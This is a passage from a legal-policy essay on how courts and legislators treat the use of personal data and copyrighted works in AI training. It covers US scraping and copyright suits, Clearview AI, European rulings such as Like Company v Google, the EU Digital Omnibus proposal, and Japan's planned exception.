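The Data Protection Commission (DPC) secured these commitments through the same kind of informal supervision that it had used with Meta. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) describes this as a voluntary, "quasi-regulatory sandbox" in which staff try to influence a product before the company processes any personal data. The work has grown quickly. Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that the DPC dealt with about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, and that AI accounted for a quarter of its contacts with companies by May 2026. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that the DPC expects more cases about agents.

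The September report's observations on AI treat legal basis and the right to object separately. Its glossary defines the assessment that a company must make if it relies on legitimate interests, with particular attention to children, but has no entry for consent, which fits how Meta's case went. Under the GDPR, people can object to processing based on legitimate interests, or withdraw their consent if the processing is based on consent. Once the DPC accepts legitimate interests as the legal basis for training, the objection form becomes users' main control.

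Early supervision suits training better than a later investigation, because nobody can reliably remove a person's data from a finished model. Early supervision led Meta to postpone its plans for almost a year and improve its objection form, and it stopped several companies from training on private messages. The disadvantage is that the regulator and the company settle the terms between themselves. The woman's brother had no part in these talks, and neither he nor a court can examine the reasons for the outcome unless the DPC publishes them.

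## Lawsuits over web-scraped training sets

The Irish regulator could negotiate with companies before they trained on private messages because the GDPR already applied to their plans. American federal law has no general rule limiting the use of data to the purpose for which it was collected, and a company needs no legal basis to train a model on what people have posted online. Americans who object to scraping have mostly sued afterward, under laws on wiretapping, computer intrusion, the capture of biometric data or copyright. Each of these laws covers a particular act, so the outcome can depend on whether the judge considers the gathering of the data, the training or the model's output.

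California comes closest to the European rule. Since 2023 its Consumer Privacy Act has let businesses use personal information only as reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose they collected it for, or to a compatible purpose they have disclosed. But the Act gives little help to a Californian whose blog ends up in a training set, because it does not cover information that people have made public themselves and lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches.

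### The class actions against OpenAI and Google

In June 2023 sixteen people sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in San Francisco. Their complaint accused OpenAI of taking 300 billion words from the internet, including personal information, and asked the court to freeze commercial use of the products until the company added safeguards. The plaintiffs thus challenged scraping, training and deployment together. They withdrew the suit that September, and a similar one by other plaintiffs took its place.

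Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the second suit in May 2024. He found the complaint so long and so full of distracting allegations that he could hardly tell whether it contained a valid claim. He also thought a court was not the place to resolve general worries about AI. He allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite the complaint, but the case seems to have ended there.

A parallel suit against Google was filed in July 2023. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed it in June 2024, also because the complaint was too long and confusing. The plaintiffs' lawyers then dropped the privacy claims and kept a copyright claim by the journalist Jill Leovy, whose book they said Google had copied. The case is now part of a copyright class action. Neither judge decided whether scraping public posts to train a model violates anyone's privacy.

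Even a well-drafted complaint would have met two obstacles. Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them claim damages because the agency had sent their reports to other businesses. The remaining 6,332 had no standing because the false alerts had stayed in the agency's files. A training set is much like those files, since a person described in it may never be able to show that any of the information was disclosed.

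Judges have applied similar reasoning to AI. Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot, a coding assistant trained on public code. In May 2023 a judge in San Francisco held that they could not claim damages for the use of their code because none of them had shown that Copilot reproduced it. The risk that it would do so was enough to let them seek an injunction. Their privacy claims failed because they had not said which private information was at stake. In November 2024 Judge Colleen McMahon in New York dismissed a suit by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet, which accused OpenAI of removing authors' names and copyright notices from articles before training. She saw no concrete injury unless the altered articles reached someone, and thought it unlikely that ChatGPT would reproduce one. Another judge in the same court let *The Intercept*, an online newspaper, proceed with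 a similar claim, so the question is unsettled. Where judges follow McMahon, training alone does not count as an injury, and a plaintiff has to wait until the system's output causes one.

The other obstacle is that the posts were public. *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) concerned a company that scraped LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees were likely to leave their jobs. A federal appeals court held that scraping pages open to anyone probably did not break the federal law against computer intrusion, and it saw little evidence that people with public profiles expected privacy in them. That may be right about strangers reading the profiles, but few people who list their jobs on LinkedIn expect their employer to buy a prediction that they will resign. The court did not have to distinguish these expectations because the dispute was about access to the pages. The Cologne court did distinguish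 them for Meta's users. It held that they could not have expected AI training before June 2024, but it let the training proceed.

### Face datasets in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 avoids much of the difficulty of proving harm. It forbids a private company to collect a scan of someone's face geometry without written notice and the person's written release. People can sue over the missing release alone, without proving that the company did anything further with the scan. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

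The law became important for AI training through Diversity in Faces, a dataset IBM released in January 2019 to help researchers make face recognition less biased. It contained about a million photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with measurements of the faces in them. The Flickr users had published the photos under licences that let others copy them, but a copyright licence from the photographer is not a release from the person whose face is measured. Two Illinois residents, Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, found that the dataset included their pictures, and in 2020 they sued IBM and several companies that had obtained it. A federal judge in Chicago let most of the case against IBM continue.

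Microsoft and Amazon won in October 2022, when Judge James Robart in Seattle ruled that the Illinois law did not apply to them because the conduct had not taken place mainly in Illinois. At Microsoft, a contractor in Washington and an intern in New York had each downloaded the dataset and found it unsuitable for their work.

Under the Illinois statute, a company breaks the law as soon as it obtains face scans without a release, so plaintiffs in these cases did not have to prove that it trained a model. What the company does with the scans afterwards matters mainly for other provisions, such as the ban on profiting from them. This makes the collection easy to judge, but gives the people in a face dataset little control over what researchers build from it.

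### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, copied billions of photos from social media and other websites. It sells police forces a tool for searching them by face. Starting in 2020, Illinois residents and others sued the company. Clearview argued that the photos were public and that the First Amendment protected its work. In August 2021, a state judge in Chicago rejected this argument in a suit brought by the American Civil Liberties Union, holding that Illinois could require consent for extracting a faceprint even from a public photograph. Clearview settled that suit in 2022 and agreed not to sell access to its database to most private companies in the United States.

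The class actions ended in March 2025, when a federal judge approved a settlement. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so the class received a claim to 23% of the company, worth about $52 million at a valuation of $225 million. The class gets paid only if Clearview goes public, is sold or is wound up, unless a court-appointed representative chooses a share of revenue instead. More than twenty state attorneys general objected because the settlement did not restrict what the company could do, and because people in the database would recover more if the company that had copied their faces did well.

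Regulators elsewhere ordered Clearview to stop. Between 2022 and 2024 the Italian, Greek, French and Dutch authorities fined it a total of €90.5 million and told it to delete the data of people in their countries. Clearview has no office in the EU and has disputed that European law applies to it. The French authority added a €5.2 million penalty in 2023 because Clearview had not complied. In the same year a British tribunal overturned the ICO's £7.5 million fine, holding that the service lay outside British data protection law because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement bodies. A higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025 because Clearview's processing was related to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain, and sent the case back. In Canada, an Alberta court agreed with Clearview in May 2025 that the province's narrow definition of publicly available information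 restricted free expression too much, but upheld the regulator's finding that mass face-matching was not a reasonable purpose.

Reading these rulings as rulings on training would be a mistake, because Clearview's product has two parts that work differently. One is a trained model that turns a photo of a face into a list of numbers, producing similar lists for photos of the same person. The other is a database with such a list for every face Clearview has copied, linked to the original photo and its web address. When a police officer uploads a picture, the model converts it, and the software compares the result with every list in the database and shows the officer the closest matches and where they came from.

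Police can find a woman through Clearview only if her photo is in its database, whether or not the photo was used to train its model. Clearview can delete her entry quickly without retraining anything, whereas a developer cannot easily remove her data from a trained model. The service is designed to return her photo, so nobody needs an attack to extract it. In 2021 the Hamburg data protection authority ordered Clearview to delete the list of numbers it held for one resident, which plainly related to him. In 2024 the same authority argued that the numbers in a language model do not relate to any identifiable person.

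The rulings against Clearview therefore mostly concern the gathering of photos and a deployment that exposes the people in them. They support the view that publishing a photo does not give permission for every use of it, but they do not settle whether someone is allowed to learn general patterns from public photos of faces and then discard the photos.

### Pirated books and lawful training

American judges have gone furthest in separating training from deployment in copyright cases. A copyright holder has the exclusive right to make copies, subject to fair use, an exception that depends on four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the work. A use with a new purpose or character counts as transformative, which helps the user's case.

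Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued the AI company Anthropic in 2024. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and thrown away the paper. It kept the files in a central library and used some of them to train its model, Claude.

Judge William Alsup ruled on each of these acts separately in June 2025. Copying books to train the model was fair use, because the purpose was highly transformative and the plaintiffs did not allege that Claude gave users infringing copies. He said infringing output would have made it a different case. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, since each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic owned. Building a permanent library from pirated copies was not fair use, and buying a copy later did not excuse having taken it.

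That left Anthropic facing a trial over the library alone, and it settled for $1.5 billion. Judge Martínez-Olguín, who had dismissed the privacy suit against Google, gave final approval in July 2026. The Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the settlement pays about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers had claimed 91% of them. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that some objectors thought this too little, but the judge disagreed. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but, unlike the companies that received the FTC's deletion orders, did not have to destroy its models. The authors kept their right to sue over Claude's output.

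Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Chhabria, in the same city, decided a similar suit against Meta, which had also used pirate libraries. Alsup had treated downloading pirated books as a wrong separate from training on them. Chhabria judged the downloading by its ultimate purpose, which was training, and found both to be fair use on the evidence before him. He added that training without permission would be unlawful in many cases, because a model can flood the market with competing works, but that the plaintiffs had not presented that argument well.

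### The first appellate ruling on training

A federal appeals court first ruled on fair use in AI training on 29 September 2026, in a case about legal research. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court decisions in which editors place "headnotes", short summaries of each legal point, above the text. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a rival search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from about ten million public court opinions.

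To train its legal search program, Ross paid a contractor for about 25,000 memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers took many of the questions from Westlaw headnotes because this made them easy to frame, and the "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The program learned from the memos which passages answer which questions, but it never showed the headnotes to Ross's users.

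Bibas (2025), in *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*, revised his own 2023 opinion and decided most of the case for Thomson Reuters, holding that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. The Third Circuit appeals court agreed. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the panel that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which a company had used a competitor's material for a highly similar purpose.

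*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains why the court rejected Ross's argument that training was an intermediate step that changed the purpose of the copying. Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find law, and Ross used them to build a tool for the same purpose, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best". Ross could have written its questions from the free opinions, and convenience did not justify copying. Taking only a tiny part of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes did not help Ross either, because each one is a complete work.

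The Third Circuit therefore judged the training by the deployment for which Ross intended it. If it had considered only the output, Ross would have had a strong case, since the output was public law. The court's approach is close to CNIL's method for systems with a known use, where the purpose of development follows from the purpose of deployment. In CNIL's example, however, the later use makes the development legitimate, and here it did the opposite. A company that trained a spelling checker on the same headnotes would have had a better argument. The method would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which competes with some of its sources but not others.

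Ross's system did not generate text, as the court stressed. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers nonetheless expect litigants to test the court's reasoning in the pending AI cases almost at once. Madigan (2026) gives the copyright owners' reading in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use.

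The court's reasoning about the market is the part of the ruling most likely to matter elsewhere. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, quotes the court's finding that the market for licensing headnotes as AI training text "is rapidly developing". This counted against Ross even though Thomson Reuters had not yet sold such licences to others. Alsup and Chhabria had both refused to count lost training licences as harm. Chhabria thought the argument was circular, because a fee is lost only if the use needed permission.

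### Like Company v Google

EU copyright law has specific exceptions rather than a general fair use exception. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive allows anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, unless the copyright holder has reserved that right. Text and data mining means automated analysis that looks for patterns, trends and correlations. The main dispute in Europe is whether Article 4 covers training generative AI.

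The first generative AI case to reach the CJEU came from Hungary. Like Company, which runs several news portals, says that Google trained its Gemini models on the company's articles and that the Gemini chatbot then reproduced them between June 2023 and May 2024. The Hungarian court asked the CJEU four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

An Advocate General advises the CJEU's judges before they decide a case. Szpunar (2026) delivered that advice in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* on 3 November, urging the Court not to answer the questions about training. Szpunar reasons that nothing supports the assumption that Google trained on the articles at issue, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publishers' right covers. American privacy plaintiffs also have difficulty proving what a system was trained on, since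 outsiders rarely know what a training set contains.

Szpunar nevertheless discusses training at length, though he warns that some of these views are provisional. He divides it further than any of the American judges did. A developer can make copies before training, when downloading and preparing text, and during training itself, and the finished model might also be a copy. In his view, training on protected works involves reproduction, so it needs either permission or an exception. The Court of Justice of the European Union's Spanish press release, *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), reports that he thinks the mining exception as a rule permits it.

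Training outside the EU raises a separate question because copyright is territorial. Each country's law governs the copies made there, and many of the largest models are trained in American data centres. The photo agency Getty Images dropped its main claim against Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, during a 2025 trial in London because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. To close this gap, the preamble to the EU's AI Act says that anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market should have a policy for respecting EU copyright, wherever the training happened. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had reasoned similarly about ChatGPT when it treated the European launch as the point at which OpenAI had to account for its training.

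The opinion treats the chatbot's answers as a separate matter. Gemini can fetch a news article while a user waits and base its reply on it, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This does not train the model, because its internal numbers stay the same. According to the press release, whether this infringes the publisher's right to control copying depends on whether the chatbot got past a technical barrier such as a paywall, and on whether the answer merely relates the facts or reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The provider also infringes the right to make articles available to the public if its answers do this systematically. It is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective steps against it.

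*First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026), a Kluwer Copyright Blog post by the copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais, describes this division between training and answering as a central feature of the opinion. After the March hearing, Guadamuz (2026), in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, had objected to some of Szpunar's questions and wondered whether the division would survive. The opinion does not bind the judges, who will rule later. Two more Hungarian cases on generative AI are pending.

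### A photograph in LAION's dataset

A German court has considered a still earlier act, the downloading of images to prepare a training dataset. LAION, a non-profit association, published a dataset of 5.85 billion pairs of image links and descriptions, which developers use to train image generators. LAION had downloaded the images and used software to check that they matched their descriptions. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued over one of his pictures, which came from a stock photo agency. The agency had stated on its website, in plain English, that nobody might use automated programs to download its content.

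The Hamburg Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. According to the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, it held that the download was itself text and data mining, because LAION had analysed the picture to learn how image and text corresponded. The exception for scientific research also applied, because LAION gave the dataset away, and it did not matter that companies could later use it commercially. The agency's ban failed because a reservation for online works must be machine-readable, and Kneschke had not shown that software in 2021 could interpret a ban written as an English sentence.

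The Hamburg judges expressly limited their reasoning on mining to the comparison of image and description and left open whether the exception covers training a generative model. Szpunar gives a provisional view on training, though no training had been proved, and firm advice on answers. The two positions are compatible, but neither gives a developer a binding ruling on training. The Hamburg court allowed a further appeal to Germany's highest civil court.

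In November 2025 a lower court in Munich ruled on a suit over nine song lyrics that GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had brought against OpenAI a year earlier. The court accepted that the copyright exception for text and data mining can cover the preparation of training data. But OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and could repeat them. The court held that a memorised text inside a model is a copy, and that the exception does not cover it because storing a whole song goes beyond analysing it. A week earlier, a London judge had held in Getty's case against Stability that Stability's model was not an infringing copy, since it did not store the images. The disagreement resembles the one between the European Data Protection Board and the Hamburg data protection authority over whether a model contains personal data.

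### From owned works to personal data

Some of this reasoning would work well for privacy, and a regulator assessing the housing association could borrow two ideas from it. Alsup's treatment of the pirate library lets a court penalise unlawful gathering of data without first deciding whether training is good or bad. Under the Third Circuit's ruling, an intended use can count against training even if the output reveals nothing.

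However, the copyright test for lawful gathering does not carry over to data protection. Alsup found it enough that Anthropic had bought one copy of a book, and Article 4 of the copyright directive requires only lawful access. The housing association and NAV had lawful access to every file they held, but people had given them the information for a tenancy or for sick pay, so training on it may still be wrong. Article 28 of the directive makes any processing of personal data under it subject to the GDPR, so the mining exception never supplies a legal basis for using people's data.

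Copyright also does not protect facts. Szpunar stresses that publishers have no monopoly over the news, only a right in how they express it. If a chatbot tells an employer about a woman's divorce in its own words, it copies no one's expression and so avoids the copyright problem, but it still discloses information she would want kept private.

The clearest difference is who can give permission. Kneschke owned his photograph and could license it, refuse to, or post a reservation in a machine-readable format. Copyright gives a person in the picture none of these powers. In 2024, Human Rights Watch found 170 photos of Brazilian children in LAION's dataset, some from family blogs, and the copyright in a family photo normally belongs to whoever took it. Under the Hamburg ruling, a website without a machine-readable reservation is open to mining. The EDPB's draft guidelines on scraping take the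 opposite position for personal data and do not treat silence as consent.

Owners can also bargain, at least in principle. In a case about payments to the press, Advocate General Szpunar took the view that a publisher must remain able to refuse the use of its work or to allow it free of charge (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation*, 2026). Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, doubts that publishers have this choice when dealing with Google and notes that no competition authority has found that they can bargain. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns of a licensing economy, run by large foreign companies, that would still not settle the question of creators' consent.

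People trade their data in a sense. In a case about Facebook's old slogan that it "is and remains free", the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Medina* (2026) reports her opinion that giving a company personal data for commercial use can be a form of payment, even though users keep the data. Someone who sells a book, by contrast, gives it up. A publisher that licenses a book for training can sign for the whole work and be bound for years, whereas people can withdraw their consent under the GDPR at any time. One record also often concerns several people, none of whom can sign for the others.

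Platforms have begun to sell licences for AI training anyway. In early 2024 the discussion site Reddit agreed to let Google train on its users' posts for a reported $60 million a year. If the man who asked ChatGPT about his divorce had described it on Reddit instead, he would have accepted Reddit's terms and Reddit would have been paid, but his former wife would have had no part in the deal.

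## The proposed EU rule that covers training and use together

European legislators are considering a rule that would name one legal basis for both training an AI system and using it. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify the EU's digital rules. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the part on the AI Act postponed some of that law's deadlines and has been in force since July 2026. The EU has not yet adopted the part on data, which would amend the GDPR.

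William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the GDPR with the proposal, lists Article 88c as entirely new. The article would let a controller that needs personal data to develop or operate an AI system or model rely on legitimate interests "where appropriate", unless another law required consent or the person's interests weighed more heavily. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* adds that the controller would have to limit the data, be open about the use and offer an unconditional right to object. A person could therefore object without giving a reason.

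### How the article disappeared and came back

The Commission's proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agree on a text. In February 2026 several governments still had reservations about the AI provisions, according to a Council note. In May, Cyprus, then chairing the Council, circulated a compromise, *Digital Omnibus* (Council of the EU, 2026), which removed Article 88c and moved much of its wording into recital 33a. Developers would have gained little from the compromise, because a recital cannot create a rule.

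Denmark complained in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that it was hard to see any real simplification for AI without Article 88c. In September, the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) asked governments to start by restoring "a clear, binding legal basis for AI development". Ireland had taken over the Council presidency by then, and a leaked Irish draft contained such an article, now numbered 88bis. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed on their position on 21 October.

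### What Article 88bis would permit

The Council's article would let a controller process personal data for the development and operation of an AI system or model on the basis of legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. Safeguards and the right to object would apply to this processing. A separate amendment to Article 9 covers special category data.

The proposed rule covers both the "development" of an AI system, which includes training and testing, and its "operation", which includes deployment. The May draft took the AI Act's broad definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content or decisions. The housing association's trained arrears model would probably qualify, but a spreadsheet that a clerk uses to compare rent with income would not. The association could therefore cite the new article for the more intrusive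 method but not for the simpler one.

Naming AI development as an interest makes more sense than naming AI operation. Building a model that predicts arrears is at least a recognisable aim, though CNIL would want it described more exactly. Operating AI, like using a computer, serves some other aim. A landlord deploys a model to screen applicants and a shop deploys one to spot thieves, so the strength of their interest depends on the screening or the security. Neither could tell from the new article whether its interest is good enough.

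The article also does not say whether a controller must assess training and use separately. It does not contradict the EDPB's 2024 advice to do so, and the association would still need one assessment for its former tenants and another for its applicants. But because the article puts "development and operation" in a single clause, a company may well write a single assessment that focuses mostly on the customers it hopes to please. Parliament could prevent this by adding a sentence that requires separate assessments.

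The balancing test enters through the reference to Article 6(1)(f). The May draft listed considerations for it in recital 31:

- whether the interest benefits the person or society, for example because the data help to detect bias;
- what people can reasonably expect, given their relationship with the controller;
- whether the controller respects technical signals with which a service limits AI development by others;
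- whether it trains with techniques that protect privacy, and guards against leaks and against the model repeating its training data;
- whether it offers more transparency and an unconditional right to object.

Most of these already appear in the EDPB's guidance. The third is slightly weaker in the recital. In its draft guidelines on scraping, the EDPB tells developers to leave out sites that clearly oppose it, while the recital only counts respecting such signals in the developer's favour.

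The Council's text offers a weaker right to object than the Commission's did. It refers to Article 21 of the GDPR, under which people must normally give reasons relating to their particular situation, and a controller can refuse if it has compelling grounds. Cornelißen reads the clause as applying to AI processing on any legal basis, which would extend Article 21 beyond legitimate interests and public tasks, the only bases it covers today apart from special rules for marketing and research. The clause would add nothing for people whose data a company uses for training on the basis of legitimate interests, because Article 21 already applies to them. A regulator could still ask for an unconditional right to object as part of the balancing test, but the law would not guarantee one.

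### Sensitive data left over in the training set

Article 88bis would not by itself lift the Article 9 prohibition that troubled the Cologne court, so the Omnibus adds an exception to that prohibition. The Council of the EU narrowed the Commission's version to "incidental and residual" data, a term the EDPB's draft guidelines on scraping also use. The exception does not cover data the developer needs for its purpose.

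Under the May draft, the developer must first take effective measures to keep such data out. If it still finds some, it must erase them. If erasing them is impossible or would take a manifestly disproportionate effort, for instance because the developer would have to rebuild the model, it must stop the data from shaping the output or reaching third parties. It must also document its assessment and monitor whether its measures work.

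The housing association could use this exception for a mention of an illness that its filters missed, but probably not for one in a letter it had copied into the training set without checking it. NAV, the Norwegian welfare agency, could not use the exception for diagnoses, because the agency chose them as input for its sick-leave model.

The exception improves on the Cologne reasoning, which protected people mentioned in others' posts only once they asked Meta to remove the data. Under the Council's approach, the developer has to act once it finds the data, whether or not anyone asks. But a developer that doesn't look for sensitive data will find little of it, so the protection depends on how strictly regulators interpret the duty to keep such data out in the first place.

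The last duty also ties permission to train to how a company deploys the model. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can filter the answers, but one that publishes its model for download, as Meta did with Llama, cannot filter the output of other people's copies. If the model has memorised someone's diagnosis, publishing the model arguably makes the diagnosis available to third parties, which the duty requires the developer to prevent. The wording could therefore work as a rule against open models, though neither the Commission nor the Council seems to have intended one.

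The May draft made another distinction between training and use. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that the exception would not cover sensitive data collected through prompts. If a man told a chatbot about his former wife's depression, the company could not treat that information as data it had collected by accident. This is sensible, because a company that invites people to discuss their lives can expect some of them to mention illness.

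### What would stay the same

Recital 30 of the May draft states that a controller must still meet all other requirements and principles of the GDPR. The compatible-use test for old data would therefore remain, and Article 88bis would not help the association pass it. The article would not help public authorities either, because they cannot rely on legitimate interests for their tasks. NAV and the Danish student aid agency would still need legislation.

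Two neighbouring amendments could matter more than Article 88bis for developers who reuse old records. One concerns scientific research, which is automatically compatible with the original purpose if the safeguards are adequate. Under the May draft, companies can conduct research and its results can serve commercial interests. But the research must be independent, contribute to general knowledge and be judged case by case, so a developer could not simply call its product research. How regulators apply these conditions will decide whether many companies can avoid the compatibility test.

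The other is a new Article 25a on pseudonymised data. The Council rejected the Commission's proposal to change the definition of personal data. Yet Cornelißen explains that under Article 25a, pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind them. Suppose the association replaces names with codes, keeps the key and passes the files to an AI company that cannot identify anyone. The association would need a legal basis for passing them on, but the AI company could train on them without a legal basis or balancing test. The files would become personal data again if the company gave them to someone who could identify the tenants. Full letters would seldom qualify, because their contents often reveal who wrote them, but columns of rents and payment dates might.

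### Whether the balancing test survives

The campaign group noyb calls the Council's position a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It argues that companies could use any personal data they can get for AI, including decades-old chats and data about people who were never their customers, because the law would automatically treat the companies as having an overriding legitimate interest. It also argues that the references to Article 21 and Article 24 (on organisational measures) add nothing, since both articles apply anyway.

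noyb is right about the references, at least where a company relies on legitimate interests. Its main claim goes further than the wording supports. Cornelißen concludes that the balancing test remains because it is part of Article 6(1)(f), and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, likewise reports that Article 6 remains the basis, although he calls it a shaky one. A company that failed the test would have no permission under Article 88bis.

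The GDPR's treatment of direct marketing is a precedent for naming a legitimate interest in advance. Recital 47 states that direct marketing "may be regarded as carried out for a legitimate interest", the same words the May draft used for AI. In 2023 the CJEU nevertheless held that the interests of Facebook's users outweighed Meta's interest in showing them personalised advertising without their consent. Recital 47 had settled only the first step of the legitimate interest test.

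The precedent does not fully answer noyb, because an article has more legal force than a recital. The Cologne judges relied on the AI Act's general aims to give Meta's interest great weight. A GDPR article on developing AI would have let them do so more confidently, and people who appear in others' old posts would have had an even harder case. The test would probably still stop a company that trains on private messages or takes far more data than it needs, but it would favour the developer in close cases.

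So the change is smaller than noyb claims and smaller than industry hoped. Beck's *Digital Omnibus* points out that companies can already rely on legitimate interests for AI, that the outcome would still depend on the data, the purpose and the risks in each case, and that nobody can easily predict what a system will derive from the data. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, sees more value in the Commission's article, because it would remove a legal uncertainty that has held back European developers and confirm that large-scale training does not always need consent. But the EDPB, CNIL and the Irish regulator already accept that last point, and the article would not make it easier for developers to know in advance whether their own training will pass the balancing test.

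### Positions on the proposal

The Commission says the amendments are clarifications that keep the same level of data protection, and Ireland's presidency makes a similar claim about the Council's version. noyb objects that the Commission used a fast-track procedure without assessing the effects on fundamental rights. Its founder, Max Schrems, had warned of a "land grab" when the Irish draft leaked, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026).

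The European data protection authorities take a position between the two. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion in February 2026. SealMetrics, a web analytics company, summarises it as accepting legitimate interests for AI development but asking for stronger safeguards on large-scale scraping, children's data and the right to object. The EDPB's draft guidelines on scraping are similar. The authorities objected more strongly to the new definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The Council dropped that change but did not restore the unconditional right to object.

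Industry associations want the package to go further. In February DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus* (2026) called it a necessary first step but "largely an administrative clean-up". The technologist Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, thinks the Commission's AI provisions would harm the European firms they are meant to help. Small companies lack the lawyers that large ones have to work through an uncertain test. The large platforms also hold the most data, so a rule that lets each company train on its own data favours them.

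Teachers' unions worry about students, who have little bargaining power. In *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), ETUCE asks governments to reject the article because it would open students' and teachers' data to AI companies. A private homework platform could try to rely on it to train a model on pupils' essays. The platform might fail the balancing test, since Article 6(1)(f) gives particular weight to children's interests, but somebody would have to bring the case after training had started.

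### Germany's vote and the timetable

Sources disagree about how Germany voted. noyb writes that the Council approved the text with Germany's support, but Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Rudl's account is more likely to be right, because it names the three countries and gives some of Germany's reasons. Germany wanted an impact assessment first, and thought websites should have to wait only three months, not four, before asking again about cookies. Cornelißen, who relies on the same outlet for the vote, adds that the German government found the protection of trade secrets too weak.

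None of these reasons concerns AI training. Frankfurt School's *Digitalregulierung Positionspapier Anhang Stellungnahme zu Einzelregelungen* (2026) records that Germany had sent the Commission its own proposals for simplifying the GDPR, and that these fed into the package. Germany may therefore have favoured easier rules for AI but voted against the package as a whole, which would explain part of the disagreement. No official list of votes seems to be public.

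Parliament has not yet decided its position. Its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that the committees' joint draft largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions. In early October, Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) still described the political camps in Parliament as far apart.

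Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission will then work out a common text, which both Parliament and the Council must approve. Until then, developers have to satisfy the GDPR as it stands.

### Japan's exception for learning general patterns

Japan's government also wants to allow AI development without consent, but its existing law is different. Japanese companies can generally use data they hold for the purposes they have announced, but they usually need consent to give personal data to another company or to obtain sensitive data. In January 2026 the Personal Information Protection Commission, Japan's regulator, published a plan to lift these two consent requirements where the recipient uses the data only to produce statistics, including AI development that counts as producing statistics. For sensitive data,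 the exception would cover material that is already public. The companies would have to publish details of the arrangement and, where they share data, agree in writing to limit its use.

The Cabinet approved a bill to this effect in April 2026 and sent it to the Diet, Japan's parliament. It was still a proposal, so companies could not yet rely on it. The bill would also introduce financial penalties for some serious violations, which Japan's law has lacked.

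The Japanese plan separates training from use more clearly than the European article does. Under the Japanese plan, a landlord could give old tenant files to a developer that learns general patterns from them, but the developer could not use the files to check on a particular tenant. This is close to the "functional separation" that European regulators recommended in 2013 for statistics and research. South Korea's new law also permits only development, but it requires the regulator to approve each project, which the Japanese exception would not.

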